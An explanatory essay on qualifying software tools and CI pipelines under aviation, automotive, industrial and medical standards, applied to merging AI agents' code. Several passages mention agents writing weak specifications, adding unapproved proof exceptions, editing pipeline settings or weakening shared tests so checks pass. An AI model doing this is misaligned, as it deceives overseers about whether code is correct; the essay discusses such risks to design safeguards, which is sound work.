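Suppose the payments company asks an agent to write its refund routine and prove that it meets a contract. A contract requiring that a refund is never negative would be easy to prove, but a routine that paid every refund twice would satisfy it. A better contract might require that total refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid. Even then, if a customer returned half of an order, the faulty routine could refund that half twice and stay within the limit. Only a contract requiring the payment to equal the approved refund would rule out the fault, and someone has to think of that requirement.

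Lavaee and colleagues call the weak version of this "vibe verification", and say that models writing their own specifications tend to choose statements that rule out almost nothing. Their prototype asks people to decide what the software should do, and two reviewers must approve the answers before the agent writes any code. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, agree in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that writing specifications has become the bottleneck now that AI makes proofs easier to produce.

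Models can also misread well-written requirements. Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*, had models turn written requirements for nine aerospace systems into statements a checker could test. They reported 46.5% verification accuracy and occasional misinterpretations of a requirement. Newer models would probably do much better, but a prover still cannot detect a misreading, because it compares the code only with the statement it receives.

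The prover can be wrong too, and Ochem lists prover faults among the things a team should still consider after a successful proof. An avionics company that dropped some of its tests because of SPARK's result would have to qualify the prover on the same terms as the static analyser described earlier, but a prover has a more precisely defined job than a CI pipeline with dozens of plug-ins.

Anything the prover accepts without proof also needs human review. In AdaCore's project, this included the failed checks that the agent had marked as justified and a rule about the range of the sine function, which Aiello's team added by hand because SPARK's built-in rule was too imprecise. A company that relies on proof should therefore prevent its agents from adding such exceptions without approval, just as it would stop them from editing the pipeline's settings.

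## The case for a lighter regime, and who would enforce one

Qualifying a pipeline to TQL-4 and verifying every change take a lot of work, and some regulated industries ask for less. Carmakers can leave a test tool unqualified if later steps in their process would probably catch its mistakes. Medical-device makers can sometimes fit their evidence about a program on a single page. A software company could adopt rules like these more easily than DO-330, but someone would still need the power to reject the company's evidence.

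### How carmakers rate a tool

Under ISO 26262, a company grades hazards by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, the strictest. It rates its tools separately, once for each way it uses them.

The first rating is tool impact. In *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*, Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch ask whether a failure of the tool could put a safety-related fault into the product or cause the company to miss one. If neither could happen, the rating is TI1. Otherwise it is TI2.

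The second rating, tool error detection, is the company's confidence that it would prevent or notice wrong output from the tool. Bagnara (2021), in *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development*, gives the three classes as high confidence (TD1), medium (TD2), and low or unknown (TD3). Together the two ratings determine the tool confidence level, or TCL:

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
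|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A company must qualify a tool at TCL2 or TCL3 but not at TCL1, as Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* explains. The names can mislead. Siemens describes TCL1 as high confidence, meaning the confidence the company already has in the tool, while Bagnara describes it as low, meaning the confidence the company still needs to establish.

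Wildmoser and colleagues give the example of a program that packs a product's files into an archive for release. The program could corrupt a file, so its impact is TI2. The company can still rate the program TD1 and leave it unqualified, even at ASIL D, if it always unpacks the archive and compares the contents with the originals, and is confident that this comparison would catch a corrupted file.

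For tools that do need qualification, ISO 26262 accepts four methods. Bagnara lists how strongly it recommends each for a TCL3 tool at ASIL C or D:

| Method | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Increased confidence from use | Recommended |
| Evaluation of the tool's development process | Recommended |
| Validation of the tool | Highly recommended |
| Development in accordance with a safety standard | Highly recommended |

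Validation is the method closest to TQL-5. The user tests the tool against its specification for one particular use, on the machines and with the exact settings the project will use. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) validated a verification tool this way. It treats a subset of the test cases as sufficient because the aim was to show that the tool detected violations accurately. An independent party then reviews the documents, whichever method is used.

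### One test runner under two standards

Suppose a car company uses a test runner on ASIL D braking software, and an aircraft company uses the same runner on Level A flight controls. Wildmoser and colleagues suggest identifying a tool's possible errors by asking whether its output could contain too many items, too few, or wrong ones. The runner could include results left over from an earlier version, lose some results, or report a failed test as passed. Any of these could hide a fault, so the car company rates the runner TI2. The aircraft company puts it under criterion 3 because the runner cannot change the airborne software.

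From there the two standards diverge, depending on what else each company does:

| What happens after the runner reports a pass | ISO 26262 | DO-178C and DO-330 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that would expose a wrong result | TD3, so TCL3 | TQL-5 |
| Engineers repeat some of the tests later with a different runner | Perhaps TD2, so TCL2 | TQL-5 |
| Engineers repeat every test before release with a different runner and investigate any disagreement | Perhaps TD1, so no qualification | TQL-5, unless the authority accepts the second run as verification of the first |
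| The company stops reviewing code because the tests pass | TCL2 or TCL3, if review was the check that would have exposed the error | TQL-4 |

Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues write in *ISO 26262*, a paper on analysing chains of tools, that DO-178C takes no account of whether later steps would catch a tool's error. That is true of the table that sets the TQL, but not of the exemption for verified output or of requests for a lower TQL. The car company has more room because it can get partial credit for a check that doesn't confirm everything the tool did.

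The last row shows that removing a check matters under both standards. In terms of Pothon's series of filters, the question under DO-178C is whether the company has removed one. The detection rating under ISO 26262 depends on how good the remaining filters are, so it weakens if the company drops a review it had relied on to catch the runner's errors.

This approach can save a lot of qualification work. Slotosch and colleagues analysed 37 tools that a company used in 136 ways to write automotive software. With the checks already in place, 11 tools needed qualification. After the company added more checks, many of which took little effort, such as having someone read a log of the commands sent to the compiler, only one tool still needed it. The analysis took an average of two days per tool. For 25 of the tools, they estimated a total of 60 days' work, compared with 120 for classifying the tools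 from a standard list and qualifying the 12 that the list flagged. The comparison assumes that qualifying a tool takes ten days, and most of the authors worked for Validas, which makes the software used in the analysis.

They also show how hard it can be to find every gap. In their example of a test system, an error that the compiler introduced into the product would probably make a test fail. But the same compiler builds the program that runs the tests, and an error there could let a faulty product pass. They propose running the tests at least once before release with a different compiler and coverage tool.

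A payments company could copy this remedy by rerunning its whole test suite every night with a second runner. At Stripe's rate of 1,300 agent-written changes a week, each nightly run would cover about 186 changes, so the cost per change would be small. But a car company can finish its second run before it sells any cars. If the payments company releases each change within minutes of merging it, a fault could misdirect money for most of a day before the second runner finds it. The company could justifiably claim the credit only for changes that wait for the nightly run, or for code where a day's errors are easy to reverse.

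The detection rating also depends on the company's judgement of itself. "High" confidence isn't defined by a number, and the company saves money by choosing it. An agent can add to the problem by weakening a test that both runners use, since their results will still agree.

In *Software Tool Qualification*, da Costa and Martins (2025) reviewed 41 studies, several of them on chains of tools. They concluded that DO-330 and ISO 26262 offer too little guidance on such chains, which now often run without anyone stepping in between tools. They also judged that one method for qualifying a test tool would satisfy ISO 26262 but not DO-330, because it verified only the tool's most critical functions. That objection applies only at TQL-4 and stricter levels.

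### IEC 61508's three classes

IEC 61508 covers safety-related electronic systems in general, and its current edition dates from 2010. EL-Sayed (2024), in *IEC 61508*, a talk from the testing company UL Solutions, describes its three classes for tools used during development:

| Class | What the tool can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Contribute nothing, directly or indirectly, to the executable code | Text editor, configuration control tool |
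| T2 | Fail to reveal a defect, but not create one in the code | Coverage tool, static analyser |
| T3 | Contribute to the executable code, and so introduce an error | Optimising compiler |

A test runner would be a T2 tool. The company must justify choosing it, record its version alongside the product's, and qualify each new version. For a T3 tool, the company also needs evidence that the tool conforms to its specification.

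EL-Sayed considers these rules lax. They do not require a company to analyse the risk from a tool's errors, and the requirements for T2 and T3 tools do not get stricter as the product's safety integrity level (SIL, graded 1 to 4) rises. A T1 tool needs no qualification even if its errors could affect safety indirectly. Some of the accepted evidence also looks weak. One of EL-Sayed's sample entries for a SIL 2 product justifies the compiler by saying that it is highly regarded and the developers have used it successfully on many projects.

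A statistical argument from past use would need far more. EL-Sayed models the chance of seeing at least one failure in *t* hours as 1 − e^(−t/m), where *m* is the average time between failures. If *m* were a million hours, that chance would reach 95% after about 3 million hours, so a company that had run the software that long without a failure could claim, with 95% confidence, that *m* was at least a million hours. A thousand machines running continuously would need 125 days to build that record, and somebody would have to notice any failure.

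The next edition moves towards ISO 26262. In the draft that EL-Sayed described, a company gets credit if it would detect the tool's errors, and the most credit if it would find them directly in the tool's input or output. At the top two of four grades of safety impact, a company with the most credit still needs evidence. A test runner at the highest grade would need the lowest of four evidence levels with the best detection, and the third level with the worst. At the lowest level, the draft highly recommends only user documentation and a plan for using the tool that includes its classification. It recommends a record of past use less strongly.

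A later draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), marks the annex containing the tool rules as normative, so companies must follow it to comply. Voting on the new edition closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC (2026) still lists it as in development, so the final table may differ from the one EL-Sayed showed.

### The FDA's risk-based approach

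The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires medical-device makers to validate the software they use to make devices or run their quality systems. *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) explains how much evidence the agency expects. FDA issued this version on 3 February 2026, replacing one from September 2025. The guidance itself is not binding, and it does not cover the design of software inside the devices.

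A manufacturer first decides whether a failure of the software could foreseeably compromise safety. If so, the software poses a high process risk, and the evidence should match the harm that the device could do. If not, lighter evidence is enough. The guidance gives the example of a program that orders materials and delivers them to the production line. The risk is not high if a qualified person checks the materials before use, but it is high if the program also does the checking.

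This distinction applies well to CI pipelines. Under the guidance, software is generally high-risk if it determines whether a product is acceptable with "limited or no additional human awareness or review". So a pipeline that merges changes to payout routing without review is high-risk, while the same pipeline with a human approver might not be. As under ISO 26262, a manufacturer can do less if later inspection would catch the error or continuous monitoring would reveal it.

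The FDA is more lenient with tools that test other software, which it treats as supporting software that often carries lower risk. Its guidance gives the example of a program that records a user's actions and turns them into automatic tests for a production system. It rates the program low-risk because the program runs in a separate test environment, so its failure should only delay updates. A separate environment stops the tool from damaging the production system directly, but the tool could still pass a faulty update, which is the main worry about a test runner.

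For lower-risk software, testers can explore the program and record what they tried, without writing test steps in advance. The FDA's sample record for a spreadsheet is about a page long and gives the spreadsheet's purpose and risk, five things the tester checked, one input error and its correction, a conclusion, and the tester's name and the date. In its guidance, the FDA also prefers system logs to screenshots and paper. A pipeline already produces logs, so most of a software company's work would be deciding how risky the software is and writing down why.

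### What the 737 MAX reviews found about delegation

An aviation authority can refuse to approve an aircraft, and the manufacturer cannot sell it for normal use without that approval. Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, the FAA lets a company's own employees make findings of compliance on the agency's behalf while the company pays them.

Official reviews examined this arrangement after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a wrong reading from one sensor. The reviews focused on the aircraft's design and the FAA's oversight, and tool qualification was not the issue.

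The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate. The panel also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees acting for the FAA. In 2021, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general also found that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident, and that Boeing's arrangements did not make the employees acting for the FAA independent enough.

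The majority staff of the House transportation committee published their own report in 2020, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*. It cites an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of responding delegates reported potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that some delegates knew about problems and did not tell the FAA.

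A special committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and that the FAA should keep delegating, with improvements. Congress also kept delegation, but a law it passed in December 2020 required the FAA to approve individual delegates and made it unlawful for a company's managers to interfere with them. An expert panel set up under that law reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but that its managers could still affect delegates' pay and their ranking for furloughs.

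The FAA used its power after the second crash by grounding the 737 MAX for 20 months. But an authority that depends on the applicant for its knowledge may not realise it has a reason to refuse.

### Who could reject a pipeline's evidence

Most software has no equivalent of FAA approval. Four possible substitutes differ in who would judge the evidence and in the consequences of rejection.

| Candidate | Who would accept the evidence | Cost of rejection |
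|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Usually the manufacturer; national authorities can inspect later | Withdrawal from the EU market; fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Government procurement | The agency buying the software | The contract |
| Independent assessor | A firm that the company hires | The certificate, and any business that depends on it |
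| Internal rule | Someone the company appoints | A delayed release |

The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most hardware and software products with a digital connection sold in the EU, has the heaviest penalties. It entered into force in December 2024. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and under the Act as adopted, its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. The Act does not mention tool qualification, but a manufacturer's technical file must describe its production processes and how it validated them. The file could reasonably include the results of submitting deliberately broken changes to a pipeline.

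Manufacturers assess most products themselves, so nobody outside the company has to read the file before a sale. Stricter rules apply to listed products, such as the software for managing privileged access that StrongDM sells, but manufacturers can still avoid an outside assessment by fully applying the relevant harmonised standards. The Act also covers only cybersecurity, and an agent that miscalculates a discount has probably not created a vulnerability.

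A payments service that runs on the company's own servers would mostly fall outside the Act. In the EU, its financial supervisor is more likely to be the enforcer. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to test, approve and verify software changes in a controlled way. A supervisor, which already has the power to order corrections, could ask how a firm knows that its pipeline's passing test results are reliable.

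Governments can tighten or loosen procurement rules faster than they can change laws. In 2022 the White House budget office told US agencies to get signed statements from suppliers confirming that the suppliers followed secure development practices. It withdrew that general requirement in January 2026 and left agencies to decide what to ask for. An agency could therefore write a pipeline requirement into its next contract, and a supplier that knowingly made a false statement about meeting it could face claims for triple damages. But such terms bind only companies that want government business, and few purchasing offices have staff who could judge a test runner's evidence.

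Independent assessors do have that expertise, as Exida's work on Codethink's build workflow shows. But the company being assessed chooses and pays them, and can try another firm if the first refuses. Bagnara, whose company sells a static analyser, warns against relying on tool certificates and says some certification agencies share the blame for misleading ones. A tool can be qualified only for a particular use, so a buyer needs to read the full report behind the certificate. The CASS (2023) template for assessments under IEC 61508 makes the individual assessor responsible for ensuring compliance, but asks users to accept a disclaimer of the scheme's own liability.

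An assessor has more power when someone else requires the assessment. The card networks require companies that handle card data to follow a common security standard, and an approved outside assessor must check the largest companies every year. The standard already requires companies to review custom software for vulnerabilities before release. If the networks added a requirement for pipeline evidence, a payments company that didn't meet it could lose its ability to process cards.

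An internal rule is the only one of the four that a company could introduce immediately, and it can cover ordinary faults as well as security. Checkout.com already has such a rule, which requires a named approver. Like Boeing's delegates, the person who judges the pipeline's evidence would work for an employer that wants the product released. The company could reduce the pressure to approve a release by choosing someone outside the team that ships the code and keeping that team's managers out of decisions about the person's pay. It could also require a written record, visible to the board, whenever a manager overrules a refusal. Boeing's delegates could at least report a problem to the FAA, but an employee who rejects a pipeline has nobody outside the company to turn to unless a regulator or customer also asks for the evidence.

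## Does qualification evidence show that a tool works?

An assessor who can reject poor evidence protects people only if good evidence means that the tool works. Anyone who wants to qualify a pipeline has to assume this, but someone who would rather verify each change doesn't, because they never rely on the tool's result. The two positions therefore disagree first on a factual question, whether tools that meet DO-330's objectives make fewer mistakes than tools that don't.

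Researchers have measured how often some tools make errors, but mostly outside the qualification process. Aviation's studies of qualification contain few measurements of tool errors.

### Random testing of compilers

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports on three years of testing compilers with Csmith, which writes random C programs. Each program performs a long calculation and prints one number summarising the result. The testers compile the program with several compilers, run each version and compare the numbers. If one version prints a different number from the rest, its compiler has probably mistranslated the program. Nobody needs to work out the right answer in advance, so a machine can run a million of these tests.

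The difficult part is writing programs with only one correct meaning. The C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined, such as signed integer overflow, and Csmith has to avoid them all because two correct compilers may treat them differently.

The team reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested, including several that companies routinely use for safety-critical embedded systems, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Each commercial compiler failed in both ways within a few hours. The one exception was a development version of CompCert, the compiler with a correctness proof, for which about six years of processor time revealed no wrong code.

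The heavily modified copy of the GCC compiler that came with a version of Ubuntu Linux had a bug that made a program treat 1 as greater than 255. The original GCC release did not have this bug, which supports DO-330's rule that users test the copy they have installed.

None of this shows that qualification failed, since avionics projects typically leave their compilers unqualified. But the compilers had large test suites, and Yang and colleagues concluded that fixed test suites are inadequate for controlling a compiler's quality. This is a problem for qualification, because a vendor's qualification kit is largely a fixed test suite.

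The team ran a million random programs through successive releases of two compilers. GCC 4.5.0 miscompiled about one program in 18,500, so a suite of 500 such programs would have had less than a 3% chance of containing one that exposed a fault. LLVM 2.4 miscompiled 7.5% of the programs, and the same suite would almost certainly have exposed the problem. A fixed suite of that size can therefore identify a bad release but provides little evidence that a fairly good one is free of faults. Handwritten tests should do better than random ones because the people who write them target difficult constructs, but they can target only the constructs they think of.

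More evidence about the tool's internals might help less than one would expect. When the team added random programs to the compilers' existing test suites, line and branch coverage of the compilers' own code hardly rose, yet the random programs exposed bugs that the suites had missed. DO-330 requires statement coverage of a tool's code at TQL-3 and decision coverage at TQL-2, and a developer who looked only at those measures would have seen little reason to add the tests that found the bugs.

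The same experiments offer some support for relying on two dissimilar tools, a practice the Forum for Aeronautical Software could not agree on. The testers never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output for a program. If that holds for other kinds of tool, agreement between two unrelated tools would be good evidence that their output is correct.

Csmith can also find faults in static analysers, according to Frama-C's post *Explaining why Csmith matters even more than previously anticipated* (2011). The developers of Frama-C, an analyser for C programs, used Csmith to debug much of one release. Early versions of that release also exposed bugs in Csmith, which had been generating some programs with undefined behaviour. The developers were writing about their own tool, so the post shows that analysers have such bugs but not how common they are.

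### Differential testing of coverage tools

Coverage tools are closer to the subject, since applicants do qualify them and many CI pipelines use them. *Hunting for Bugs in Code Coverage Tools via Randomized Differential Testing* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) compared gcov and llvm-cov, the free tools that accompany the GCC and Clang compilers. Its system, C2V, ran a million programs from Csmith and 2,862 from the compilers' test suites under both tools and looked for lines where the two reports differed.

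The reports disagreed for about 32% of the Csmith programs that finished in time. Many of these disagreements had the same cause, so the team filtered out likely duplicates and cut the remaining programs down to a few lines each. They sent the tools' developers 83 bug reports and counted 70 as confirmed.

| What the tool did | gcov | llvm-cov | Effect on a company claiming coverage credit |
|---|---|---|---|
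| Marked code that never ran as executed | 18 | 16 | Untested code goes unnoticed |
| Marked code that ran as never executed | 13 | 5 | Engineers investigate a gap that isn't there |
| Gave the wrong number of executions | 11 | 7 | Usually none, because the code did run |

The dangerous faults are in the first row and make up almost half the total. In one example, a short program requests memory, returns 0 if the request fails, and otherwise stores a number and returns 1. The request succeeded and the program returned 1, but llvm-cov marked both return statements as executed. On a real project, the statement that handles the failure could go untested without anyone knowing.

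The total of 70 may be slightly too high. The team counted an llvm-cov bug as confirmed if Clang's developers had seen the report and nobody had objected. Zhang, Jia and colleagues later concluded in *DEBCOVDIFF* that two of the reports probably described the same bug.

Zhang and colleagues compared September 2024 versions of the same two tools on real software, using 47 packages from Debian Linux. They found 34 new bugs: two made llvm-cov crash and 32 produced wrong reports. They checked 18 of the line-coverage bugs against the versions that C2V had tested, and 12 were already present. Random testing with Csmith could not easily have exposed most of the 18, because at least 14 needed combinations of language features that appeared in none of 300,000 programs it generated.

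One of the new bugs closely resembles the invented fault in the earlier example, where a coverage tool treated two conditions as one. A decision in the code had three conditions, two of them inside a macro (a named abbreviation that the compiler expands) from a separate file. llvm-cov listed only two conditions in its MC/DC report. A company could have shown that both listed conditions had an independent effect and claimed full MC/DC, even though the report omitted a condition. llvm-cov also reported that one branch had run 18.4 quintillion times, which was a clue that something was wrong.

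On ordinary code, though, the tools agreed most of the time. Their line counts differed on 199 of the 168,549 lines compared, and their MC/DC reports differed on 30 of 7,527 decisions. Only one of those 30 was a case where the tools listed the same number of conditions but disagreed about which ones the tests had covered, and it came from a difference between two accepted definitions of MC/DC. Over three quarters of the disagreements the team inspected came from similar differences in convention. However, the comparison of line counts left out every line that one tool marked as executed and the other did not, and the most dangerous faults would appear in those lines.

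### Whether TQL-5 tests would have found the faults

Both teams tested recent versions of the tools as their developers supplied them, not copies an applicant had prepared for a project. Whether a company would have noticed a problem while qualifying either tool at TQL-5 depends on the fault.

Qualification tests could plausibly catch the bug that made llvm-cov wrongly mark a return statement. The company's first requirement in the earlier example was that the tool list every statement that no test executed, and an engineer would naturally test this with a branch that never runs. If the engineer happened to write the branch like the code that triggered the bug, the test would fail and expose it. The tests would probably miss the wrong execution counts, but that would do no harm, because a company claiming statement coverage only needs to know whether a line ran.

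The missing condition would be much harder to catch. It was missing only when the macro came from a system file and used its argument in a particular way, and few engineers would think to test that combination. Validation gives the company a second chance to catch the error. If the project's code contained such a macro, an engineer would notice the missing condition by counting the conditions by hand, but not by only checking that the report looked complete.

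The analysis of known problems could be as useful as the tests. Of the 70 bugs that C2V found, gcov's developers decided not to fix 17, and 12 of those made gcov mark code as executed when it had never run. All 17 are in GCC's public bug database, so a company that qualified gcov afterwards could look them up and ban the affected constructs or check that code by hand. Many of the bugs had been in released versions for years before the 2019 study, and a company that qualified gcov during that time would have found no reports of them.

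TQL-5 evidence would therefore probably have caught the simpler faults and the published ones, but missed many that needed an unusual combination of features. The company could improve its chances by adding its own random tests. C2V's developers needed one server and about four months of intermittent work, including the time to build their system. But none of the 14 objectives at TQL-5 requires random testing, so a company can satisfy all of them with a few dozen tests that the tool's developers would also have thought of.

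None of these three teams tested a test runner, so applying their results to one takes some guesswork. A runner has a simpler job than a compiler or a coverage tool, so a fixed set of deliberately broken changes could cover a larger share of what can go wrong. But a runner must also handle crashes, timeouts and parallel tests, and timing faults are hard to reproduce with any fixed set.

### What aviation's own studies measured

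*Assessment of Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems* (Kornecki, Brixius and colleagues, 2007) reports on a study the FAA funded in the early 2000s. The researchers looked for criteria by which companies and authorities could judge development tools, which DO-178B defines as tools that could put errors into airborne software. They sent 570 emails asking about experience with qualification. Fewer than 7% of recipients replied, and only 11 people gave any information. The team used these replies and other informal contacts to compile a short list of qualified tools, including a code generator used for autopilots on Eurocopter helicopters and for the Airbus A340-600.

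The team also ran experiments. In the larger one, 14 graduate students used six development tools to write control software for a simulated microwave oven, working from ten requirements. The team recorded how long the students took, how much code the tools generated, how well the students could trace that code to the requirements and what they thought of the tools. The students rated the tools at about 2.3 out of 5. With so few participants, the results were not statistically significant, and the experiment did not compare fault rates in qualified and unqualified tools.

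The researchers had also hoped to assess how developers had specified, designed and tested the tools. DO-330 now requires evidence of this from TQL-4 upwards. They gave up because they could not get access to any tool that a company had built for its own use, and vendors of commercial tools treated their development records as trade secrets. If a team working for the FAA could not see this evidence, outside researchers will struggle to find out whether tools with better evidence work better.

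Later researchers have mostly studied other questions. Da Costa and Martins reviewed 41 studies, selected from more than 1,180 search results. Their five research questions covered the approaches and methods companies use to qualify tools, the activities involved, the documents produced and the difficulties people meet. None was about whether the qualified tools had fewer faults. Da Costa and Martins also called for more research on chains of tools.

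### Reasons that nobody wrote down

Holloway and Graydon found that DO-178C seldom explains why its objectives should work. Without measurements, such an explanation would at least give critics something to test.

The committee that wrote DO-178C tried to produce a full rationale. Its members generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but agreed much less about why. They agreed least about why a given objective should apply at one software level and not another. Holloway and Graydon suggest that this may help explain why applicants report different treatment from different assessors. Holloway and Graydon also found it hard to judge whether the evidence for a particular objective is enough without knowing the details of the project.

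Their reconstruction of DO-330's argument at TQL-5 has a similar gap. The argument is that the tool is correct because the user carried out the required processes adequately. Only two of the 14 objectives directly require someone to judge what the installed tool does: the test against the operational requirements and the check that the tool suits the project. Most of the others support those two. Version control, for instance, ensures that engineers use the copy that somebody tested. These precautions are sensible, but they don't provide an estimate of how many faults will remain, and a software company deciding whether to drop its code reviews needs at least a rough one.

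### The safety record

The usual reply is that the system works, because software that meets these standards has flown for decades with very few failures. Some people Kornecki and colleagues consulted cited the industry's "spotless record" as a reason to carry on as before. Heimdahl, Leveson and colleagues (2016) made a more careful version of this argument in *Software Assurance Approaches, Considerations, and Limitations*, another study for the FAA, which looked for cheaper alternatives to DO-178B. They concluded that avionics software was expensive but "relatively free from errors", and found no evidence that the industry needed to change its approach radically.

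They also cite computer scientist John Rushby, who said in 2013 that every commercial avionics software incident reported by then came from wrong requirements for individual components. Each component met its own requirements, but together they did not do what the larger system needed. If he is right, none of those incidents happened because a tool inserted a coding error or failed to report one. This is evidence in favour of the whole process, since it suggests that very few coding errors survive to cause trouble in flight.

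The good record is much weaker evidence for tool qualification in particular. Kornecki (2007) points out in *Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems Handbook* that many development tools contributed to that record without being qualified. Companies checked the tools' output instead, which usually cost less and earned the same approval. The record therefore reflects both methods, and nobody has separated their contributions.

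Comparing software from before and after 1992, when DO-178B introduced tool qualification, would not separate them either. DO-178B was a complete rewrite that also increased the number of software levels, and aircraft, programming languages and testing methods have all changed since. DO-330's five tool qualification levels are newer still. Heimdahl and colleagues considered DO-178C only towards the end of their work, so their favourable verdict is weak evidence about DO-330.

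Even a large difference between tools might not show up in the incident record. In the earlier example, which used invented miss rates, a qualified analyser missed one overflow in 100 and the later tests missed one in ten. If programmers on each project make 50 overflow errors, an average of 0.05 errors per project survive both checks, or ten across 200 projects. If one in 1,000 of the surviving errors ever causes an incident, the expected number of incidents is 0.01. An unqualified analyser that missed five times as many overflows would raise that to 0.05, but the most likely record in both cases is no incidents.

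The record also can't show what companies lose when a tool takes over a person's work. Heimdahl and colleagues note that skilled engineers may catch other problems while they carry out a task. An engineer checking the layout of code, for example, might notice that a limit looks wrong. Heimdahl and colleagues say the effects of replacing people with automation are not well known and need more study. DO-330's comparison between a tool and the process it replaces can easily leave out the extra problems an engineer would have noticed.

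The record also carries over poorly to software companies because a qualified tool in aviation is one check among many, and most of the others stay in place. A company that merges an agent's changes because the pipeline passed may have few other checks left, so it depends far more on the pipeline's reliability.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could measure the effect of qualification directly by planting faults in a tool and seeing who finds them. They might make 100 copies of one coverage tool, each with a different fault, along with some unaltered copies. For realistic faults, they could start with the 34 bugs in which gcov or llvm-cov marked unexecuted code as executed.

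Three groups of engineers would then decide which copies were fit for use, without knowing which had faults. The first group would follow DO-330 at TQL-5. The second would do whatever its company normally does before adopting a tool, and the third would spend as many hours as the first on random differential testing. Each group would write its tests once and run them on every copy, so testing 100 copies would not take 100 times as much work as testing one. The researchers would count how many faulty copies and how many sound copies each group rejected.

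If the first group caught 70 of the 100 faults and the second caught 50, chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. With only the 34 known bugs, a gap between the same percentages could plausibly be due to chance. The experiment would understate the value of qualification in one respect, because the analysis of known problems can't help find planted faults, which nobody will have reported.

A cheaper study could compare coverage tools that already come with qualification kits with similar tools that don't, by running them all on programs with known gaps in their testing and counting the gaps each tool misses. Its results would be harder to interpret, because vendors that sell kits may employ more careful developers, whose tools would have done better even without qualification.

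The first design would also work for a CI pipeline. Someone could alter copies of an open-source test runner so that they occasionally lose a result, report a crashed test as a pass or reuse an old result after the environment has changed. A second person, who had not seen the alterations, would run the payments company's ten broken changes against each altered copy. This would probably take the company a few weeks, and the share of faults caught would help it decide whether qualification was worth 40 days of work a year.

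## Does a passing run show that an agent's code is right?

A faulty change can pass either because the test runner misreports a failed test, which is tool error, or because none of the tests detects the fault, which means the tests are inadequate. Tool qualification deals only with tool error, so a company whose runner never made a mistake could still regularly merge faulty code that its tests miss.

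Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, an audit of 33 studies. They call a patch "plausible" if it passes a given set of tests and "correct" only if the program then does what its requirements say. A plausible patch may be incorrect if the tests are inadequate, and a patch that a faulty tool reports as passing may not even be plausible.

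Early program-repair tools searched through variants of a faulty program until one passed its tests. Other researchers reran archived patches from such tools and found that some did not give the intended test results, while others passed but broke features. In one set-up, the tool was repairing the PHP interpreter, and the patched interpreter helped to judge its own tests.

### How much a perfect runner would help

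In an invented example, agents submit 1,000 changes, and 100 of them are faulty. The company's tests fail on 80 of the faulty changes, and the runner wrongly reports one failing run in 1,000 as a pass.

| How a faulty change gets accepted | Expected number |
|---|---|
| No test detects the fault | 20 |
| A test fails, but the runner reports a pass (80 × 1/1,000) | 0.08 |
| Total | 20.08 |

A perfect runner would eliminate only the 0.08 faulty changes that the runner lets through. At Stripe's rate of 1,300 agent-written changes a week, that would prevent about one faulty change every ten weeks, while the tests would still miss 26 a week. Improving the tests to catch 90 of the 100 faults would prevent over a hundred times as many faulty changes as perfecting the runner. The runner would have to report one in four failing runs as passing before it let through as many faulty changes as the tests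 do.

A runner's errors may come all at once, a danger that the average doesn't show. If an upgrade made the runner skip every test for one week in the year, about 1.5 of the 80 detectable faults would get through, 19 times as many as before, and all in the same week. If the company submitted the deliberately broken changes described earlier every night, it would discover the problem within a day. Qualification is probably most useful against sudden failures like this.

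### How aviation deals with inadequate tests

DO-330 leaves the quality of the airborne software's tests to DO-178C, whose rules apply whether a person or a tool runs the tests. Engineers write the tests from requirements, including tests with abnormal inputs. Reviewers compare the test cases and procedures with those requirements. Engineers then check that every requirement has tests and use structural coverage to look for code that the tests missed. At the higher software levels, someone other than the author must do much of this checking.

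These safeguards weaken if one agent writes both the code and its tests. Suppose the online shop's rule is to convert a mixed-currency order to euros and take 10% off the total. A customer orders goods for €80 and $50 when a dollar is worth €0.90. The order comes to €125, so the discount should be €12.50. But the agent has only a bug report that mixed orders get the wrong discount, and it assumes the discount applies to the euro goods alone. It writes code that returns €8.00 and a test that checks for €8.00.

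The test passes, and it may well run every line the agent changed. A colleague who wrote a test from the shop's rule would have expected €12.50, and the agent's code would have failed that test. As Wu and colleagues point out, a new test can check more behaviour and still rest on the same misreading that produced the faulty patch.

Coverage is also less informative when an agent writes tests by looking at its own code. In avionics, a line that the requirements-based tests never reach may be code that nobody asked for. The agent's tests can reach every line, so coverage no longer helps to find unrequested code.

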